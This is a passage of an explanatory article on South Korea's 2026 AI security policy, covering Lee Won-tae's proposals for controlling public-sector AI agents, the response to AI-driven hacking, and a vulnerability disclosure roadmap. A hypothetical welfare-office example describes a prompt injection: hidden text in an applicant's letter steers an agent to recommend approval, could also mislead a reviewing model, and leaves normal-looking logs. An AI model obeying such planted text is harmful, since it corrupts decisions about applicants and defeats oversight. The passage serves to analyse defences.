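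The case for putting a policy researcher in charge of a technical agency is stronger than it first appears, because many of the obstacles to sharing threat information were legal and commercial. An engineer has no special advantage in persuading companies to report attacks or in reconciling those reports with data protection law. Yoon Ji-young, who led KISA's legal research team, argued in September 2023 that South Korea needed institutional as well as technical responses to cyberattacks and should learn from new European Union law. She wanted policy to focus on keeping essential services running through an attack, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cybersecurity Requires Policy Approach... Focus on 'Resilience' After Hacking Attacks*. Yoon worked for Lee's agency, so she is not a fully independent witness on the value of policy expertise, but her argument fits the problems that outside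 researchers found in C-TAS.

A president from a policy institute has to rely on others to judge what a technology can do, and Lee's timetable for AI analysis looks optimistic in hindsight. But many engineers made similar promises in 2021, so his background may have had nothing to do with it.

Lee Sang-jung, a former head of the cyber investigation division at the Supreme Prosecutors' Office, succeeded Lee Won-tae on 18 January 2024 and promised a digital environment in which citizens and businesses could feel secure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sang-jung, Former Head of the Supreme Prosecutors' Office Cyber Investigation Division*. Lee Won-tae had completed his term, so the appointment of someone with a different background does not imply criticism of him.

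## Lee's 2026 programme for securing AI agents and public-sector AI

By April 2026 Lee was a specially appointed professor at Kookmin University and chaired the security body of the National AI Strategy Committee. That month the state decorated him for his work on technology regulation, personal data and private-sector cybersecurity, according to Kookmin University's *Awarded the Order of Civil Merit (Red Ribbon)* (2026).

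### The Security Special Committee

President Lee Jae-myung chairs the Strategy Committee, which replaced an earlier National AI Committee under a decree of 4 September 2025 and launched four days later. The decree gave the new committee added powers to deliberate and decide on long-term strategy, coordinate the ministries' AI projects and check whether the ministries carry them out. The law firm Shin & Kim expected it to do more than advise.

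On 23 September the Strategy Committee added task forces on education, security and the regions to its eight subcommittees, according to Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Yoon-Young Kim Appointed Member of National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberation Body* (2025). The Security Special Committee appears to have grown out of the security task force. ZDNet Korea had described Lee as the special committee's chair by 21 April 2026, but the date of his appointment is unclear.

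The special committee's known work is monitoring and drafting. It followed developments in AI hacking during 2026, and in September the Strategy Committee assigned it to prepare a "K-AI cybersecurity framework" compatible with international systems, as 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*. The science ministry is responsible for carrying out policy and the presidential office for coordinating between ministries, according to 장 (2026) in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. Lee can therefore only advise unless the Strategy Committee adopts his proposals and holds ministries to them. Nothing suggests that he could order a ministry to disconnect an unsafe AI system.

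### The Korean response to Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. 최 and 안 wrote that Mythos found flaws people had missed for 27 years. By May the participants had found more than 16,000 vulnerabilities in their own products and in open-source software.

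The science ministry called AI companies and security experts to a roundtable on 8 May. Participants heard how an attacker using another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, could find weaknesses and get into accounts. Some participants thought Mythos was overrated. Asia Business Daily's *Government Responds to 'Mythos Security Shock'* (2026) reports that the experts worried more about a sudden surge in newly discovered flaws, because many Korean organisations run old systems that they can't patch quickly.

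On 13 May the presidential National Security Office brought the ministries together and set up a joint team of technical experts. Asia Business Daily's *National Security Office Holds Meeting to Review AI Hacking Threats* reported that the science ministry was to lead for companies, the National Intelligence Service (NIS) for public bodies and the defence ministry for the armed forces. The financial regulator held its own meeting with banks' security chiefs on 22 May, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026).

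A fuller plan for the private sector followed on 29 May. A new centre at KISA would collect information on flaws and patches and send it to about 28,000 corporate security chiefs. Small companies would get help listing the components of their software. The science ministry would also join an OpenAI programme that gives governments access to the company's models, and would move the country's information security onto Korean AI from 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the goal "AI security sovereignty". Access to foreign models makes sense as a stopgap, but the timetable is tight because the ministry had only just begun to promote Korean models specialised in security.

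These measures dealt mainly with attackers who use AI and with flaws in ordinary software, but in August Lee was concerned about the AI that officials themselves were using.

### Lee's post of 30 August 2026

Lee published his argument on Facebook, under a title describing cybersecurity as the foundation of an "intelligence-producing nation" (지능생산국가). He was referring to government projects such as "AI Champion" and "AI Government Lab", in which officials write code with AI and use agents to connect to outside data and systems. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Lee did not object to the projects but warned, as quoted by 방, that "the speed of innovation" could become the speed of risk if they spread without common security standards and testing tools.

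Nine days after the warning, the Strategy Committee announced that it would standardise the public sector's interfaces for connecting software and AI models to speed up adoption. Common interfaces let an agent built in one office reach data in many others. If each office also sets its own security rules, the office with the weakest rules can expose everyone's data.

Lee wanted a security process that covers public-sector AI from development through testing and release to operation. He asked who gave an AI its authority, whether anyone can trace its judgements and actions, and whether someone can withdraw the authority and stop the system when it behaves abnormally. These questions are about responsibility as much as technology. For example, even a perfect log of the tax records an agent read would not show who is responsible for any damage if nobody can name the official who gave it access.

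He then urged three changes in what he called the grammar of security. One is a move from controlling access, meaning who may enter a system, to controlling behaviour. Korean banks have relied on a strict form of access control called network segregation, which keeps internal computers apart from the internet. But an agent that has to use outside services can't work under segregation, and in July 2026 the financial regulator said it would move quickly to lift the rule for firms with enough AI and security skill, according to Financial News' *Lee Eok-won* (2026). Without segregation, what an agent does after it enters a system matters much more.

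Lee also wanted constant verification to replace one-time 인증, a word that can mean authentication, as when a user logs in, or certification, as when an auditor approves a company. Both meanings fit, because an attacker can take over an agent after a valid login, and a certificate can go out of date the day after an inspection. The Strategy Committee had made the point about certificates in February, in its *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a roadmap for finding and repairing security flaws. The telecom companies SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus and the online retailer Coupang all held the main Korean security certificate, which auditors review once a year, but all had security incidents.

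The last change is from preventing incidents to cyber resilience, a term Lee used in his KISA years for quick recovery after an attack. The idea had wide support by then. At a June forum that KISDI co-hosted, the lawyer Jeong Se-jin also argued for regulation built around resilience, because existing defences block only known risks, DigitalToday reported. In its roadmap, however, the Strategy Committee promises a shift from after-the-fact response to prevention, nearly the reverse of Lee's formula. An office can pursue both aims by repairing flaws and keeping backups, but they compete for money and staff, and Lee did not say which should come first.

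### An illustration: the welfare office's agent

In a hypothetical example, an official in a city welfare office builds an agent to prepare applications for a decision. The agent reads each case file and calls an outside company's service to check the applicant's address.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for this agent would list the model and its version, the data used to adapt it, the software libraries, the address service and the supplier of each. If a researcher finds a flaw in one library, the city can search its lists and find every agent that contains it within minutes. Without the lists, staff have to contact each department. The May plan already supports such lists for ordinary software. An AIBOM adds the model and its data, which are harder to describe because a supplier may not disclose a model's training data. An AIBOM can show which model the city used, but not whether that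 model treats applicants fairly.

Non-human identity (NHI) management covers what the agent is allowed to do. Running the agent under the official's own login is the simplest option but a bad one, because the agent can then open everything she can and the log doesn't show which of them acted. NHI management instead gives the agent its own account, with a named official responsible for it. The account might let the agent read the forty files assigned that day and contact the address service, then expire in the evening. If the agent tries to open a neighbour's file, the system blocks and records the attempt.

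Good access control is enough up to this point. But suppose the agent sends the address service an applicant's whole file, including a medical diagnosis. It had permission to read the file and to contact the service, so both checks pass. Control of behaviour requires a further rule, such as that only the address may be sent out, and a program that inspects each message before it goes. When that program raises an alarm, the responsible official can cancel the agent's account and stop the system, but she can't recall a diagnosis that has already been sent. She also needs a way to process the remaining applications by hand, or the city will hesitate to switch the agent off.

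Software can check rules about files, addresses and message contents quite reliably, but checking an agent's judgement is much harder. An applicant could upload a letter with hidden text telling the agent to recommend approval. The agent would then open the right file, contact the right service and write a recommendation, and the log would look normal. A second AI model could review the recommendations, but the same letter might mislead it too. Lee wanted to protect the model's judgement as well as its data, and for Korea to be able to explain and verify the intelligence it produces. He named no test for either aim in the passages that 방 quoted.

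So his demand for verification is realistic for an agent's actions but only partly realistic for its reasons. The sensible response for the welfare office is to let the agent gather and sort information, leave the decision to an official, and have people recheck a random sample of the agent's work. That would reduce the savings that made the agent attractive.

### The vulnerability disclosure programme

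The committee's roadmap of 25 February 2026 is the most detailed part of the security programme, and it predates Mythos. It was a response to a rise in reported security incidents, from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, and to an intrusion into the government's administrative network. The roadmap is an institutional document, so its wording is not evidence of Lee's views.

It combines a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) with coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). In the VDP, an organisation publishes which of its systems outsiders may test, how they should report a flaw and when they may talk about it. CVD begins when a well-meaning hacker finds a flaw in one of the permitted systems and reports it. The organisation repairs the flaw by a deadline, for which the committee gives the example of 90 days from receipt. It then agrees with the hacker on how to publish the flaw and the repair,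 and either side may stay anonymous. For small organisations, KISA would receive and sort the reports.

South Korea rarely publishes the security flaws that people report. KISA and the science ministry already reward people for reporting them, but companies have no duty to fix them. In 2025 the two bodies received 2,525 reports, rewarded 781 and published 3, compared with 71 published in 2020. Other organisations that use a faulty product may therefore never learn that they are at risk.

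It is hard to decide what to do when a company ignores a report, because publishing the flaw warns its customers but also helps attackers. The government's action plan proposes letting researchers make a limited disclosure if a manufacturer has not supplied a patch within a reasonable time, again with 90 days as the example. This is a fair compromise when human hackers are the ones finding flaws, but it looks generous to manufacturers now that AI can find the same flaw independently long before the 90 days are over.

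The legal obstacle is Article 48 of the Information and Communications Network Act, which prohibits intrusion into networks. Korean authorities treat even well-meant intrusion as illegal, so the existing reward scheme covers products such as software but not live services. The United States, by contrast, has required federal agencies to publish disclosure policies since 2020, and its Justice Department declared in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith research.

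The Strategy Committee wants to start with a pilot under current law, in which five to ten companies or public bodies invite hackers to test their systems. The science ministry would run the pilot for companies and the NIS would run it for public bodies, with regulators clarifying the legal risks in advance. Guidelines and wider voluntary participation would follow by 2027. After that, amendments would protect hackers from prosecution and make the scheme compulsory for public bodies. The committee scheduled the pilot for the second half of 2026. At the end of August it was still pursuing both the pilot and the legislation, according to 최 and 안, and it is unclear whether the first tests have begun. Until the law changes, hackers' legal safety depends on staying within what a participant has agreed to.

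Agents make that boundary difficult. The welfare office could authorise hackers to test its agent but not the address service, which belongs to someone else. In an example from the committee's own research, Microsoft promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules but warns them that it can't bind third parties. The Korean pilot will also exclude tests that infringe other people's rights. Some of the connections that worried Lee may therefore stay outside the scheme.

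The best evidence that disclosure works comes from the US Defense Department. In 2016, about 1,400 hackers found 138 valid flaws in its systems in 24 days for about 75,000 dollars, while an audit by a security company would have cost more than a million. But the hackers submitted 1,189 reports, so someone had to read and reject more than a thousand. The committee's other examples are weaker. For example, it compared a 1,000-dollar reward from the e-commerce platform Shopify with some 70 billion won in fines, lawsuits and repairs that might not have occurred.

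AI is likely to increase the number of reports, good and bad. The committee already feared that reports could overwhelm organisations without dedicated staff, and it proposed an AI platform to analyse and check them. Without a similar platform, the programme could identify more flaws than organisations have time to fix.

### Security as industrial policy

Lee called security a core industrial policy and a national security strategy that could turn South Korea from a consumer of AI into a global supplier. He argued that good models alone won't make the country competitive. He said it must also control what its models learn, whose data and infrastructure they run on, and how far its agents may act, because foreign customers will want AI they can trust.

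This fits the Strategy Committee's ambitions closely. Ha Jung-woo, its full-time vice chair, wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers and an indispensable part of the global AI supply chain, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026). But customers may not pay extra for security, because they often can't judge it before something goes wrong. The committee also observed that companies put off security spending because the costs come at once and the benefits later.

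Lee proposed that spending on AI security should grow along with spending on AI, and that the state should create a market for Korean security companies through public procurement and trials. He wanted these companies' ability to discover, verify and respond to new attacks to count as part of the nation's productive capacity.

Lee gave no figure for the cost. DigitalToday reported that the government's AI budget is 9.9 trillion won. As an illustration, setting aside 5 per cent of that for security would come to about 495 billion won, and 1 per cent would come to 99 billion. Much of the expense would recur every year, because constant verification needs people to read alarms, and logs of what agents read in case files are sensitive records that need protection.

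Public procurement may be poorly suited to buying automated checks on AI agents. At a National Assembly forum in April, critics complained that the state still prices software by the labour involved and prefers to buy services, according to DigitalToday (2026). A supplier paid according to the labour it uses has little reason to automate these checks, which no city could do by hand.

There is a good case for buying Korean products. A foreign company or government can withdraw access to a model, and South Korea's small security firms need a first large customer before they can sell abroad. But an office might buy a weaker product because it is Korean. The welfare applicant gains nothing from a Korean monitoring tool that misses the leak of her diagnosis. A protected supplier also has less reason to improve, which would hurt the exports Lee hopes for.

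The two aims conflict less if the state pays for tested performance. One useful model is in the roadmap, where the committee wants to favour bidders that run a disclosure programme. Any supplier can meet that condition by opening its products to outside testing, and Korean firms that do it well would have proof to show foreign buyers. A preference based on nationality alone would give them a sale without that proof. Lee's post is compatible with either policy.

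### The October 2026 debate on slowing AI development

In the autumn of 2026, calls to slow the development of AI, mostly from large American technology companies, reached South Korea. The Strategy Committee discussed them at a seminar on 1 October and rejected a slowdown. Ha accepted that the technology had become more dangerous but said that safe frontier AI (leading-edge models) was essential for South Korea to join the top three. The committee proposed building up such models while advancing verification and control even faster, as 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*.

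It is unclear whether Lee spoke at the seminar, so the committee's answer can't be attributed to him. His August post is similar in one respect. He wrote that a country's ability to control intelligence must grow as it produces more of it, and he proposed more spending on security rather than less AI.

The committee's position has a reasonable basis, since South Korea is behind the United States and China, and a pause in Seoul alone would do little to slow them. But the plan depends on security being able to catch up whenever it is needed. More money can pay for better logs, faster patches and more inspectors, but it can't guarantee that there will be a reliable way to verify an agent's judgement by the time a ministry wants to deploy the agent.

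A country can also keep developing AI quickly but be slow to use it where mistakes are serious. The welfare office could wait to connect its agent until it can name who is responsible, trace what the agent does and switch it off. Lee's questions would work well as conditions to meet before connecting an agent, but he did not say what should happen to a project that fails them.
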